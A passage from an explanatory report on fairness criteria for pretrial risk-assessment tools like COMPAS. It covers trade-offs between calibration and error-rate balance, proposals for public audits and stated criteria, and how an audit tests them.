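Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a tool can pass every test on any finite list and still fail another, even when the base rates are equal. For example, a tool could flag 30% of each group but mostly young people in one and mostly older people in the other. A developer who shows that a tool meets a stated criterion has therefore not shown that it is fair in every respect.

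### What it costs to equalize the rates

If the court in the invented example requires equal false positive rates, it can flag more people in group B or fewer in group A.

To raise group B's false positive rate to 25.8%, the court has to increase the number of false positives in that group from 80 to 196. The riskiest people it has not yet flagged are at the 30% level, where seven in ten have no new arrest, so it has to flag about 166 of them. About 50 of those would have had a new arrest and 116 would not. Only 46% of flagged people in group B now have a new arrest, so predictive parity is lost. The court also flags most of group B's people at the 30% level but none of group A's.

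To lower group A's rate to 10.5%, the court has to stop flagging about 237 of the 400 people at the top level, about 142 of whom would have a new arrest. Predictive parity still holds, because everyone still flagged has a 60% chance of a new arrest. But the false negative rate in group A rises to 74%, compared with 50% in group B. The court now flags everyone in group B with a 60% risk but only 41% of the people in group A with the same risk.

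Full error rate balance also requires equal false negative rates. If group A's flags stay the same, the court must flag another 116 people in group B who have no new arrest and about 32 who have one. Flagging only people at the 30% level would include too many with a new arrest. The court could reach the right mix by flagging about 84 people at the 30% level and 64 at the 10% level, but it would leave another 116 people at the 30% level unflagged. It would be flagging lower-risk people instead of higher-risk ones solely to match the error rates of the two groups.

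The court could instead insist on flagging the riskiest people in each group first. Apart from flagging nobody or everybody, the only solution is then to flag about 674 people in group A and 634 in group B, almost two-thirds of everyone.

Equal flagging rates are simpler to arrange. The court can keep the total at 600 by flagging 300 people in each group. To do this, it stops flagging 100 people at the top level in group A, 60 of whom would have a new arrest, and instead flags 100 people at the 30% level in group B, 30 of whom would have one. As a result, the court fails to flag 30 more people who would have a new arrest.

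| Rule | Flagged (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False negative rate (A, B) | Share of flagged people with a new arrest (A, B) | Flagged, no new arrest | Not flagged, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top level only | 400, 200 | 25.8%, 10.5% | 36.8%, 50.0% | 60%, 60% | 240 | 260 |
| Equal false positive rates, by flagging more of B | 400, 366 | 25.8%, 25.8% | 36.8%, 29.3% | 60%, 46% | 356 | 210 |
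| Equal false positive rates, by flagging fewer of A | 163, 200 | 10.5%, 10.5% | 74.2%, 50.0% | 60%, 60% | 145 | 402 |
| Both error rates equal, A unchanged | 400, 348 | 25.8%, 25.8% | 36.8%, 36.8% | 60%, 44% | 356 | 228 |
| Equal flagging rates | 300, 300 | 19.4%, 19.7% | 52.6%, 37.5% | 60%, 50% | 270 | 290 |

The false positive rates in the bottom row nearly match only by coincidence. The last two columns matter more because they count the people each rule harms. Flagging more people in group B equalizes the false positive rates without helping anyone in group A. Flagging fewer people in group A helps that group's defendants but leads to additional offenses that harm others.

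A good argument against using different cut-offs for different groups is that the same risk level carries the same trade-off in each group. Flagging people at the 30% level produces seven false positives for every three correct flags, or about 2.3 for each correct one. The court should flag people at this level in both groups if preventing a new arrest is worth more than 2.3 wrongful flags, and in neither if it is worth less. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* cites estimates that a false negative does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive, which would favor flagging them all. Those ratios depend heavily on how much weight one gives to the harm of jailing someone needlessly.

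Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove the general version. They assume detaining any person has the same cost, c, measured in violent crimes prevented. The net benefit of detaining someone with risk r is r − c, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. Requiring equal detention rates or equal false positive rates generally leads to a different cut-off for each race. A black defendant might then go free while an equally risky white defendant stays in jail. American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, to such a rule.

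The proof includes only immediate costs and benefits. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that detention can do more harm in some cases, such as when a defendant is the sole caretaker of her children, and that a rule may have long-term effects their measure omits. Someone who thinks that another detention does more damage in a heavily policed neighborhood could accept the mathematics and still reject the single cut-off.

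### The measured cost in Broward County

The 2017 study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated these trade-offs with ProPublica's data. The sample was 3,377 black and white defendants whom the researchers could follow for two years, and the outcome was an arrest for a violent crime. The researchers replaced the COMPAS scores with a new model built from the other available facts, excluding race. They compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

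| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detained people who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The increases are relative to a rule with a single cut-off, so a 9% increase means 109 violent crimes for every 100 under that rule. "Low-risk" people are those the single cut-off would have released. The increases occur because the number of people detained is fixed, so each low-risk person in jail takes the place of a higher-risk person who goes free.

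The single cut-off also had a drawback, because it would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no arrest for a violent crime, the figures would have been 32% and 14%. The study estimates how much more crime equality would bring, but it does not establish that the increase is too high.

These percentages come from simulations of rules that no court had adopted, using data from one county that are now more than a decade old. The simulated rules decide every case, whereas a judge can ignore a score. The percentages are best treated as a historical example of how large the trade-off can be. The invented example gives a similar result: equal flagging rates raise the number of unflagged people with a new arrest by 12%, from 260 to 290.

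*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes another model trained on ProPublica's records, whose best cut-offs depended heavily on the fairness criterion. When the share of unflagged people with a new arrest had to be the same for each race, the best cut-offs were very different. The invented score also fails this test, since 23% of unflagged people in group A have a new arrest, compared with 15% in group B.

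In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject how earlier researchers measured the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They used causal methods to separate the racial bias in the COMPAS dataset from the bias a model adds, and report that common models worsen the bias already in the data. They also argue that fairness constraints need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. Because rearrest data partly reflect policing, a rule that predicts rearrest less accurately might predict violent offending as well or better.

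In the invented example, equal flagging rates meant flagging 100 people in group B who had a 30% chance of a new arrest instead of 100 people in group A who had a 60% chance. If police watched group A so much more closely that the chance of a new *offense* was actually 45% for both sets of people, the swap would lead to more recorded arrests among people not flagged but no more crime.

The dispute is therefore largely about how badly arrests misrepresent offending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that arrest data can be biased but think the problem is smaller for violent crime. They cite research finding that the racial distribution of people arrested for violent offenses matched victims' reports. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. If they are right, the 7% and 9% figures are not reliable estimates of additional crime, but it is also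 hard to show that there is no additional crime. The Broward estimates are more informative than a count of all arrests would be, because they leave out the minor offenses for which enforcement varies most.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by predicting an outcome that courts observe directly. New York City, for example, focused on missed court dates (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform*). Base rates for missing court may still differ between groups, though, and the equation then applies as before.

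### The cost of leaving out protected traits

Excluding a protected trait can weaken a tool's predictions, depending on how much the trait adds to them. In the Broward study, adding race to the new model did not improve its area under the curve.

Leaving out sex can do more harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women in Broward County were significantly less likely to be arrested again than men with similar characteristics. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, common recidivism tools that ignore sex tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. A court could then jail women whose risk of reoffending is much lower than predicted. Depending on the data, a developer who promises a tool that both ignores sex and is calibrated for men and women may be unable to deliver it.

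### How a calibrated score can hide discrimination

Even a tool that judges people only by race can be calibrated, so a developer could use individual facts for one group, ignore them for another, and still produce a calibrated score. Calibration may nevertheless seem the safest promise to a developer because a calibrated score is compatible with a single cut-off and needs no special rule for any group.

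Suppose the developer of the invented tool wants to protect group B. The developer leaves group A's scores unchanged and gives everyone in group B a score of 24%, their base rate, so the scores are still calibrated. With a cut-off of 40%, the court flags 400 people in group A and nobody in group B, not even the 200 people who originally scored 60%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a similar example in which both races have a base rate of 20%, but the tool separates only black defendants into low, average and high risk. They compare this to redlining, in which lenders denied loans to creditworthy minority applicants by judging them on their neighborhoods instead of their own finances. Unlike redlining, the unfair risk tool ignores information about the group it favors rather than the group it harms.

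An auditor who compared accuracy by group would notice the crude version, because a tool that gives everyone in group B the same score cannot rank them. The developer could make the problem harder to detect by adding random noise to the facts about one group before estimating its risk. This pulls that group's scores toward the average but keeps them calibrated, so nobody could tell from the scores and outcomes alone whether the developer had added noise or the group's behavior really was harder to predict. The study therefore recommends inspecting the algorithm itself. It found no evidence that any organization had done this deliberately, but carelessness can have the same effect.

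The same method can produce equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar on when a calibrated score can do this. In the invented example, the court flagged 348 people in group B to balance both error rates. The developer could give all of them a score of 44%, their actual rate of new arrests. Every score would still be calibrated, and a single cut-off of 40% would give both groups the same false positive and false negative rates.

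This shows that the common summary, "calibration and equal error rates are incompatible", is too strong for a tool with one cut-off. It is consistent with both impossibility results, because predictive parity fails (60% against 44%) and the average scores still differ. The drawback is that the 64 people with a 10% risk now have the same score as people with a 60% risk, so a judge who sees only the score cannot tell them apart.

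A score can also lose its calibration when a developer simplifies it into a few broad categories. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that such categories are often not calibrated when groups have different distributions of risk. If the invented tool merged its two lower levels into one category called "not high", that label would mean a 23% chance of a new arrest in group A and 15% in group B, even though the underlying estimates had not changed. Anyone who promises calibration should therefore state whether the promise covers the detailed score or the category that the judge sees.

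### Is approximate fairness good enough?

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which no real tool would achieve. A developer might promise that several rates will each differ between groups by no more than five percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted differences shrink toward zero, the groups' base rates must approach equality or the tool must approach perfect prediction. A five-point tolerance therefore leaves some room for unequal base rates and imperfect prediction.

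Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tried to measure that room. They searched a grid of base rates, false positive rates, false negative rates and values of v, and counted the combinations that satisfied the equation for two groups at once. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations worked when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

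They then used real data on students, borrowers, diabetes patients and American households. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a trait such as sex or race, they checked whether a tool could select a set of people that kept all three rates close across groups without lowering v. It could in 29 cases, and selecting fewer people often made it easier. One of the three exceptions was a German test that 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students failed. A suitable set did exist for commuting times by race, despite a larger gap of 21 points.

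The result is encouraging but limited. None of the data came from courts. More importantly, the computer used people's actual outcomes to search for suitable people, and no court has that information at a bail hearing. The experiment shows that a fair selection usually exists, but not that anyone could train a tool to find it, which Bell and colleagues leave as the next step.

The invented example is difficult but not hopeless. Its base rates differ by 14 points. Suppose that the court flags 190 people in group A and 140 in group B, all from the top level:

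| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 12.3% | 7.4% | 4.9 points |
| False negative rate | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The two groups are within five points of each other on all three rates. Compared with flagging the whole top level, the court wrongly flags 108 fewer people but misses another 162 who have a new arrest. It also has to flag 190 of the 400 top-level people in group A (48%) and 140 of the 200 in group B (70%), although all 600 have the same score. The developer could truthfully claim approximate fairness on three criteria, but a person in group B might reasonably ask why the same score was more likely to lead to jail for him.

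Matsui Smola and Smola likewise find that approximate fairness is possible with some loss of predictive power. They study methods that remove information about group membership from the data before anyone builds a tool. When base rates differ, removing all of this information also removes everything useful for prediction, but removing part of it does not. The larger the difference in base rates, the more fairness a developer has to give up to keep the same predictive power.

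Courts and legislatures can reduce the harm each choice causes in ways that a developer cannot. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the cut-off so that the court detains fewer people of every race, or replacing detention with community supervision. Supervision does not change the error rates, but it makes each false positive less harmful.

The stakes are different when a score decides who gets help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a program that pays for rides to court in a city where black residents live farther from the courthouse. Spending the budget as efficiently as possible produced 730 additional appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to black residents. Giving them half of the rides produced 710. When the researchers described a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% chose the most efficient option, and most were willing to give up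 some appearances for a different balance. But a small survey about free rides is weak evidence of what people would accept if the trade-off involved violent crime.

A more ambitious approach is to change the base rates themselves. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people who decide whether to obey a rule partly based on how the system will classify them. In this model, a tool can satisfy both error rate balance and predictive parity, for instance if the consequences of a flag differ by group. The equation still applies, so an imperfect tool can satisfy both only if people's responses make the base rates equal. The model assumes that defendants respond predictably to incentives. Different penalties by race would also be at least as hard to defend in an American court as different cut-offs.

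## Who has proposed stated criteria and public audits, and what would the proposals require?

No tool can satisfy every fairness criterion, so someone has to choose which one it should meet, and someone else should check whether it does. Proposals to divide this work appeared as the tools spread. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green 2020) reports that by 2017 a quarter of Americans lived in a place that used a pretrial risk tool, up from 10% four years earlier.

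The main proposals all call for some kind of outside review. They differ on who should choose the fairness criterion, and several don't specify what should happen to a tool that fails. The closest match to a "fairness proposition", a term none of them uses, is the *Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (2022), a general scheme for companies. Under it, a company would disclose which fairness metrics it used and the resulting trade-offs, and would release its data for public inspection or an outside audit. The scheme is "comply or explain", so a company could decline if it gave its reasons.

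### The main proposals

In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a plan modeled partly on the environmental impact statements in which American federal agencies evaluate the effects of proposed actions. Before adopting a risk tool, an agency would publish the tool's purpose and reach, assess it for inaccuracy and bias, and explain how outside researchers could examine it once it was in use. The public could comment before the agency decided, and could later challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct. The plan also covers tools that an agency gets free or through a grant, which ordinary purchasing rules can miss.

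The plan does not require the agency to commit to a fairness criterion. An agency could report figures like those from Broward County, where COMPAS met predictive parity but not error rate balance, without saying which result mattered. Canada's government later required its own agencies to complete a checklist version of these assessments, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*.

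Civil rights groups took a harder line in 2018. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* is a statement with 119 signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP. The groups want courts to end cash bail without adopting risk tools, but they set conditions for places that use the tools anyway:

- The jurisdiction chooses a fairness measure, or a combination of measures, with help from residents and independent data scientists.
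- The tool never recommends detention, and its design treats a false positive as far worse than a false negative.
- If an independent audit does not find that the tool has reduced the number of people detained before trial, the jurisdiction stops using it until someone has recalibrated it.

The groups say no racial group should bear an undue burden of errors, which suggests error rate balance. They also list predictive parity as an option, so a county could adopt the criterion that COMPAS met. Their proposal has the clearest penalty of any, but the penalty depends on the number of people in jail rather than on the fairness measure.

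The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, academic laboratories and advocacy groups, followed in 2019 with its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. It drew up ten requirements for risk tools and judged them "largely unfulfilled". Requirement 2 is to measure and reduce bias. The Partnership says the right method depends on what "fair" means in a particular use, which it regards as a question of law, policy and ethics as well as statistics. Requirement 7 makes policymakers responsible for ensuring that the tools reflect public policy goals.

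The Partnership on AI's *Requirement 10* would require each jurisdiction to periodically publish an independent review or audit of every risk tool it uses. An outside body of members such as statisticians, judges, prosecutors, public defenders and people who have been in prison would oversee the work, and the public would be able to comment on the findings and methods. The requirement includes no consequence for a tool that fails. It also depends on data that courts often lack. When some of the Partnership's members tried to assess a California bail law, they could not find data or studies showing how the definition of "high risk" would affect the number of people held.

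In *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input* (2024), Bliss, Butler and colleagues, most of them computer scientists, advised the research arm of the US Department of Justice to exclude proprietary tools from pretrial detention and write independent audits into purchasing procedures. They argue that courts lose little by refusing secret formulas, since the PSA predicts about as accurately as COMPAS. They also want periodic local audits that use several measures of disparity between groups, because the same score can mean different things in different places. Among released defendants who score 6 on the PSA, the rearrest rate in San Francisco is double that in Kentucky or Kansas. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, a separate response to the same request by Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues, also called for independent testing and for models that people can interpret.

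In 2025, Communications of the ACM published a shorter version of the computer scientists' advice, *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. It includes a standard close to a fairness proposition: outsiders should be able to test whether a tool has the accuracy and characteristics "claimed by its developers". But if a developer claimed nothing about fairness, an auditor would have no fairness claim to test.

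The most detailed proposal comes from a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organization. The task force's members include AI developers, police executives, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. The Council's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls for agencies to acknowledge trade-offs openly, assess effects on demographic groups and compare a tool's bias with that of human decision-makers. The Council's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) gives steps for applying the principles when choosing, buying and monitoring a tool. Any tool that influences pretrial release counts as a "substantial risk" and needs a full reassessment every year.

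The Council on Criminal Justice sets out the contract terms in a separate procurement guide, *Appendix F*. Under these terms, the agency specifies fairness metrics suited to its context, and the vendor proposes metrics for judging the tool's success. Independent experts have a right to audit, and the agency can end the contract over poor performance or concerns about rights.

The procurement guide has no clause on publishing an audit, so an agency that copied only the contract terms could end up arguing with the vendor over whether it may release one. Under the main framework, all agencies should publish regular reports on a tool's performance, including how often staff override it. For substantial-risk tools, experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency should test the tool and "publicly share results", with appropriate confidentiality protections. The whole framework is advisory,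 and the Council on Criminal Justice invites agencies to adapt it.

It is unclear whether the framework covers the simplest tools. The Council limits it to AI, and its 2025 principles distinguish risk assessments based on machine learning from checklists with fixed rules. A county could argue that the PSA, which adds up points for nine factors, is a checklist. Bliss and colleagues avoid this problem by including even a spreadsheet if it automatically calculates a risk score meant to guide a decision.

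| Proposal | Who picks the criterion? | Who audits? | Are results public? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reisman and colleagues, 2018 | Nobody has to pick one | The agency, then outside researchers | The agency's own assessment is | People can challenge the assessment or the use |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2018 | The jurisdiction, with residents and data scientists | Independent data scientists | The public can inspect how the tool works | Withdrawal until recalibrated, if detention has not fallen |
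| Partnership on AI, 2019 | Policymakers set the goals; the criterion is open | Independent reviewers under an outside body | Yes, with private details removed | Not stated in Requirement 10 |
| Bliss and colleagues, 2024 | Not stated; audits use several measures | Independent auditors in each jurisdiction | Not stated | Correction of the bias |
| Council on Criminal Justice, 2026 | The agency | Experts independent of vendor and agency | Yes, with confidentiality protections | No launch if a pilot reveals harms that nobody can mitigate; a right to end the contract |

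### Why state the criterion before the results?

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two ways to make a tool look fair that resemble p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. Someone can test the tool on many metrics and publish only the favorable ones, or keep a single metric and add or drop traits such as race, sex and age until the tool looks fair. Meding and Hagendorff use the COMPAS dispute to illustrate the problem of choosing between metrics, but they do not say that Northpointe or ProPublica engaged in fairness hacking on purpose.

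An analyst using the Broward data could test COMPAS for predictive parity or error rate balance, at a cut-off of 5 or 8, for all new offenses or only violent ones, with the tolerance stated as a difference or a ratio. COMPAS passes some of these 16 tests and fails others. If a company can choose its test after seeing the results, a pass is weak evidence that the tool is fair in any sense the public cares about.

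Critics can exploit the same freedom. Suppose a tool treats every group equally, and a critic makes 20 comparisons between groups, each with a 5% chance of showing a disparity by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer who had named the groups and the tolerance in advance could fairly reply that the critic had searched for a failure.

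Meding and Hagendorff suggest a remedy from science, which is to register a study's plan with a neutral party beforehand and publish the result whatever it is. They think existing safeguards against p-hacking can also prevent people from selecting convenient traits. They are less hopeful about the choice between metrics, where they consider countermeasures "still in their infancy". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* also recommends clearly stated standards to guard against audits that only create an appearance of accountability.

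The Council on Criminal Justice comes closest to this approach. It tells agencies to run a pilot and to set the criteria for success beforehand. Publishing those criteria before the pilot begins would be a small addition and would stop an agency from quietly changing them afterward.

A developer that commits to a criterion in advance can still choose one it expects its tool to meet, since it has usually studied its own data. The commitment still has some value because it covers future defendants in places where the developer may never have tested the tool. A fixed criterion can also be a bad one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* treats several of the standard criteria as problematic themselves, which is a reason to let a jurisdiction revise its choice. The revision should apply only to later audits, so that nobody can use it to turn a failure into a pass.

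### Should the developer or a public body choose?

The developer is well placed to choose the fairness criterion because it knows the tool best, controls the scoring, and may supply the same tool to dozens of counties. If one county insisted on predictive parity and another on error rate balance, one scoring table with one cut-off could not satisfy both where base rates differ between groups. A developer that chose the test also could not object, as Northpointe did in 2016, that the auditor used the wrong one.

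The main argument for having a public body choose the fairness criterion is that the choice determines who suffers from the tool's mistakes. In the invented court of the previous section, one way to equalize false positive rates was to flag more people in group B, 116 of them wrongly. A developer has no obvious authority to decide whether equality justifies those errors, and it has a commercial interest in choosing a test that its product will pass. The Partnership on AI and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights both leave such decisions to public authorities. Consumer Reports (2022), writing about algorithms in general, concluded that government "must be the one to set standards" for testing and auditing, especially where the legal effects are significant.

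However, public bodies may lack the expertise for this work. Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, found that most criminal justice agencies cannot assemble the expertise to evaluate these products, while vendors market directly to the people who use them. A small county whose contract template includes the instruction "specify fairness metrics" may ask the vendor what to write, in which case the vendor would choose the criterion that the contract presents as the county's.

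Astrachan and colleagues, who worked with the Council's task force, recommend permanent expert bodies that many agencies could share. They examined four kinds of institution and found that none did well on every test. Sentencing commissions came closest to a good balance, because they combine members from different parts of the justice system with a permanent research staff, but they are harder to create than advisory committees. Nguyen and colleagues look instead to the tests that American judges use to review discrimination.

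A public body can also have a conflict of interest. Virginia's Department of Criminal Justice Services, for example, would have one if it chose the fairness criterion for its own tool, the VPRAI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights addresses a different conflict by excluding groups with a stake in more detention from choosing the tool.

On balance, the public should choose the fairness criteria, preferably through a state body with its own statisticians. The developer should still make a narrower promise about what it controls, such as calibration within groups. The state body would decide whether error rates must also match across groups at the cut-off, and how closely. A developer could then supply one tool to many counties without deciding for them which errors matter most.

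### What do state contracts contain?

A public body that has chosen a criterion can write it into a vendor's contract, but most state AI contracts seem to contain little about fairness. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency, including audit rights, and 3.0% concerned cybersecurity. Only 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability, a category that includes bias testing and bans on discrimination.

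About 90 of the 3,771 provisions (2.4%) deal with fairness. One good clause may be enough for a contract, but even if each of the 90 were in a different contract, about 125 of the 215 contracts would have none. The contracts cover AI of every kind, so these figures do not show how often contracts for court tools include fairness clauses.

Gaps in these contracts can last for years and spread to other states. In a larger set of about 600 state AI contracts, the average length was seven years. More than four-fifths went through a cooperative purchasing program, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. A well-drafted fairness clause could spread the same way.

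Michigan's experience suggests that a system's failure does not automatically lead to better contracts. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's automated unemployment insurance system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the contract for that system nor the one for its replacement had any meaningful provision for bias testing or independent audits.

Kim and Kesari recommend that vendors complete a fact sheet that includes bias audit results before a state awards or renews a contract. Applied to court tools, this requirement would give vendors a financial reason to submit to an audit, which the Partnership's Requirement 10 does not. It would have less effect on tools that a state agency or a foundation supplies, because there may be no purchase to withhold.

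### Could audits legitimize tools that courts should not use?

Green's objection applies even to well-designed audits. He argues that risk tools direct attention to how courts decide whom to detain, and away from whether they should detain people for predicted crimes at all. The US Supreme Court upheld that practice only in 1987. A procedure that looks neutral and precise makes the resulting detention look more acceptable. Green calls this "losing by winning", a phrase from legal scholarship for victories that strengthen the system the winners wanted to change. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights similarly warns that the tools give courts an "undeserved imprimatur of impartiality".

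A fairer tool would not satisfy Green, because he traces racial disparities to two sources. One is human bias in the data, as when heavier policing exaggerates a group's risk. The other is real inequality between groups, which he attributes to historical oppression. Correcting the data removes the exaggeration, but an accurate tool will still flag more people in a group that oppression has put at higher risk. He would address that higher risk through housing, health care and employment instead of detention.

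The criteria partly support this objection. Green reports that in 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered its risk tool to recommend detention in every case. If a court tool did the same, every group would have a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero. The tool would satisfy both error rate balance and equal flagging rates, so an honest auditor who tested only those criteria would have to pass it.

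Labels create a similar problem. According to Green, the highest risk category in some tools corresponds to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%. A tool could be perfectly calibrated by race and still label people high risk when 96% of them would not be arrested again. Bliss and colleagues propose giving judges a percentage and naming the outcome it predicts, because mock jurors in experiments greatly overestimated the probability behind labels such as "high risk".

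In defense of audits, Bliss and colleagues point out that researchers can audit a tool for accuracy and bias in ways that they cannot audit a judge, who may not know the real reasons for a decision. Abandoning the tool would leave the judge's biases in place and make them harder to measure. But judges still make the decision when they have a tool, so the fair comparison is between courts that use one and courts that do not. The Partnership on AI suggests this comparison to policymakers as one baseline, but making it requires more than an audit of the scores.

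A more pragmatic reply, in The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained*, is that the tools are already in use, so the question is how to use them, not whether to. This is a poor reason to keep a harmful tool, because a county can stop using it. Some of the proposals also allow for rejecting a tool. Reisman and colleagues want the public to help decide "where – or if" a system is acceptable, and the Council on Criminal Justice recommends a strong presumption against any tool with substantial risk and little benefit.

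The better reply is that an audit need not be an endorsement if failing it has consequences. Outside scrutiny can help a tool's critics as well as its defenders, and ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS helped the critics. Green's evidence that audits help defenders comes largely from other reforms, such as a 1984 federal law that was meant to make sentencing fairer but was followed by more imprisonment and wider racial disparities. That history makes his concern plausible, but he does not measure whether audits make judges or voters more willing to accept detention.

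Reformers can reduce the danger by auditing how many people a court detains as well as how evenly the errors fall. The Leadership Conference's rule would reject any tool that recommends detention for everyone, whatever its error rates. People who believe courts should never jail anyone for a crime they might commit would still object, because no audit result could show that the practice is just.

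## How does an audit test a stated criterion, and what can it not detect?

The calculations in an audit of a pretrial risk tool are fairly simple. Most of the difficulty comes from incomplete or inaccurate records. Courts never learn what detained people would have done if released, police do not catch everyone who offends, and official files often contain errors about race and ethnicity.

### Who should do the audit?

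*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts financial auditing methods to algorithms. It proposes a "criterion audit", a public audit whose criteria must themselves be public, and precise enough for the auditor to reach a clear answer on each one.

An auditor counts as independent under this model if it has no contract with the organization it audits. If that organization pays the auditor, the model requires strict safeguards, such as a ban on selling the organization other services, legal liability for false assurance, or selection of the auditor by the government. Northpointe's studies of COMPAS would not qualify as independent audits. ProPublica's analysis would not either, because the reporters were independent but had no formal access to the tool.

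The auditor can test the tool directly or review tests that the developer has done. Reviewing is cheaper for a large organization with its own audit staff, but direct testing gives better protection against rubber-stamping. Direct testing is practical for most pretrial tools, which have only a few inputs. The people who proposed the criterion audit have carried out such audits of hiring software under a New York City law, so they know the practical problems but may also benefit if such audits become more common.

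### The audit step by step

Suppose a county uses a tool with six risk levels and imposes stricter conditions on people at level 5 or above. The developer has promised that, at each level, the shares of people in groups A and B who are arrested again within six months will differ by no more than five percentage points. The county has promised that the two groups' false positive rates at its cut-off will also differ by no more than five points.

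The auditor defines every term of these promises before looking at any outcomes, then links each score to court and arrest records. State identification numbers based on fingerprints are safer than names and birth dates, which ProPublica used. A failed match makes a person appear to have no new arrest. If matches fail more often in one group, perhaps because clerks record two-part surnames inconsistently, the tool will seem to overestimate that group's risk. The auditor should check a sample from each group by hand and publish the error rates.

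An audit has to follow every defendant for the same length of time. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) describes a routine validation as taking defendants released in one place during a set period and calculating the rearrest rate at each score over one or two years. Some pretrial audits instead count arrests until the case ends, which can create a false difference between groups. If 3% of the people not yet rearrested are rearrested each month, the total rearrested is about 11% after four months and 22% after eight, so a group whose cases take twice as long will look almost twice as risky. A fixed period avoids this, though it may include arrests after a short case has ended.

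The auditor can now plot the share of people with a new arrest at each level:

| Level | Group A: released people | Group A: new arrest | Group B: released people | Group B: new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 310 | 13% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 14% | 550 | 18% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 20% | 1,200 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,100 | 27% | 900 | 33% |
| 5 | 750 | 36% | 700 | 43% |
| 6 | 250 | 46% | 340 | 53% |
| **Total** | 6,000 | 21.4% | 4,000 | 30.5% |

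On a graph, both lines would rise with the score, with group B's above group A's throughout. A regression tests whether the gap could be due to chance:

log odds of a new arrest = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

The odds are the chance of a new arrest divided by the chance of none, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. "Group" is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If c and d are both zero, the same score means the same risk in both groups. Otherwise, the score shows differential prediction.

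In the example, the odds in group B are a third higher than in group A at every level, which makes c about 0.29 and d zero. The tool therefore underestimates group B's risk compared with group A's. The group-by-score term, d, matters when the lines have different slopes. If group B's rates rose only from 15% at level 1 to 38% at level 6, the tool would underestimate the group's risk at the lowest levels and overestimate it at the highest. In a regression with only a group term, these errors could cancel out and leave a coefficient near zero.

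The auditor then reads the local release matrix to find the cut-off the court uses, and calculates error rates at that cut-off. At level 5, the false positive rate is 13% in group A (616 of 4,716) and 20% in group B (560 of 2,780). If the auditor had used level 6, the gap would have been only three percentage points, and the county would have seemed to keep its promise.

The two tests suggest opposite kinds of bias. The calibration test shows that the scores are too low for group B, while the error rate test shows that the tool wrongly flags people in group B too often. Both results are correct, as in the COMPAS dispute.

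Finally, the auditor reports the uncertainty. The gap in false positive rates is 7.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.9, so the county has broken its promise. At level 3, the gap in new arrests is 5 points, with an interval of 1.8 to 8.2. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the auditor cannot tell whether it exceeds the five-point tolerance. A good fairness proposition would specify in advance how to treat such a result.

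### How many people does an audit need?

Suppose that 20% of group A and 25% of group B have a new arrest at a particular score. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of released people needed in each group is approximately:

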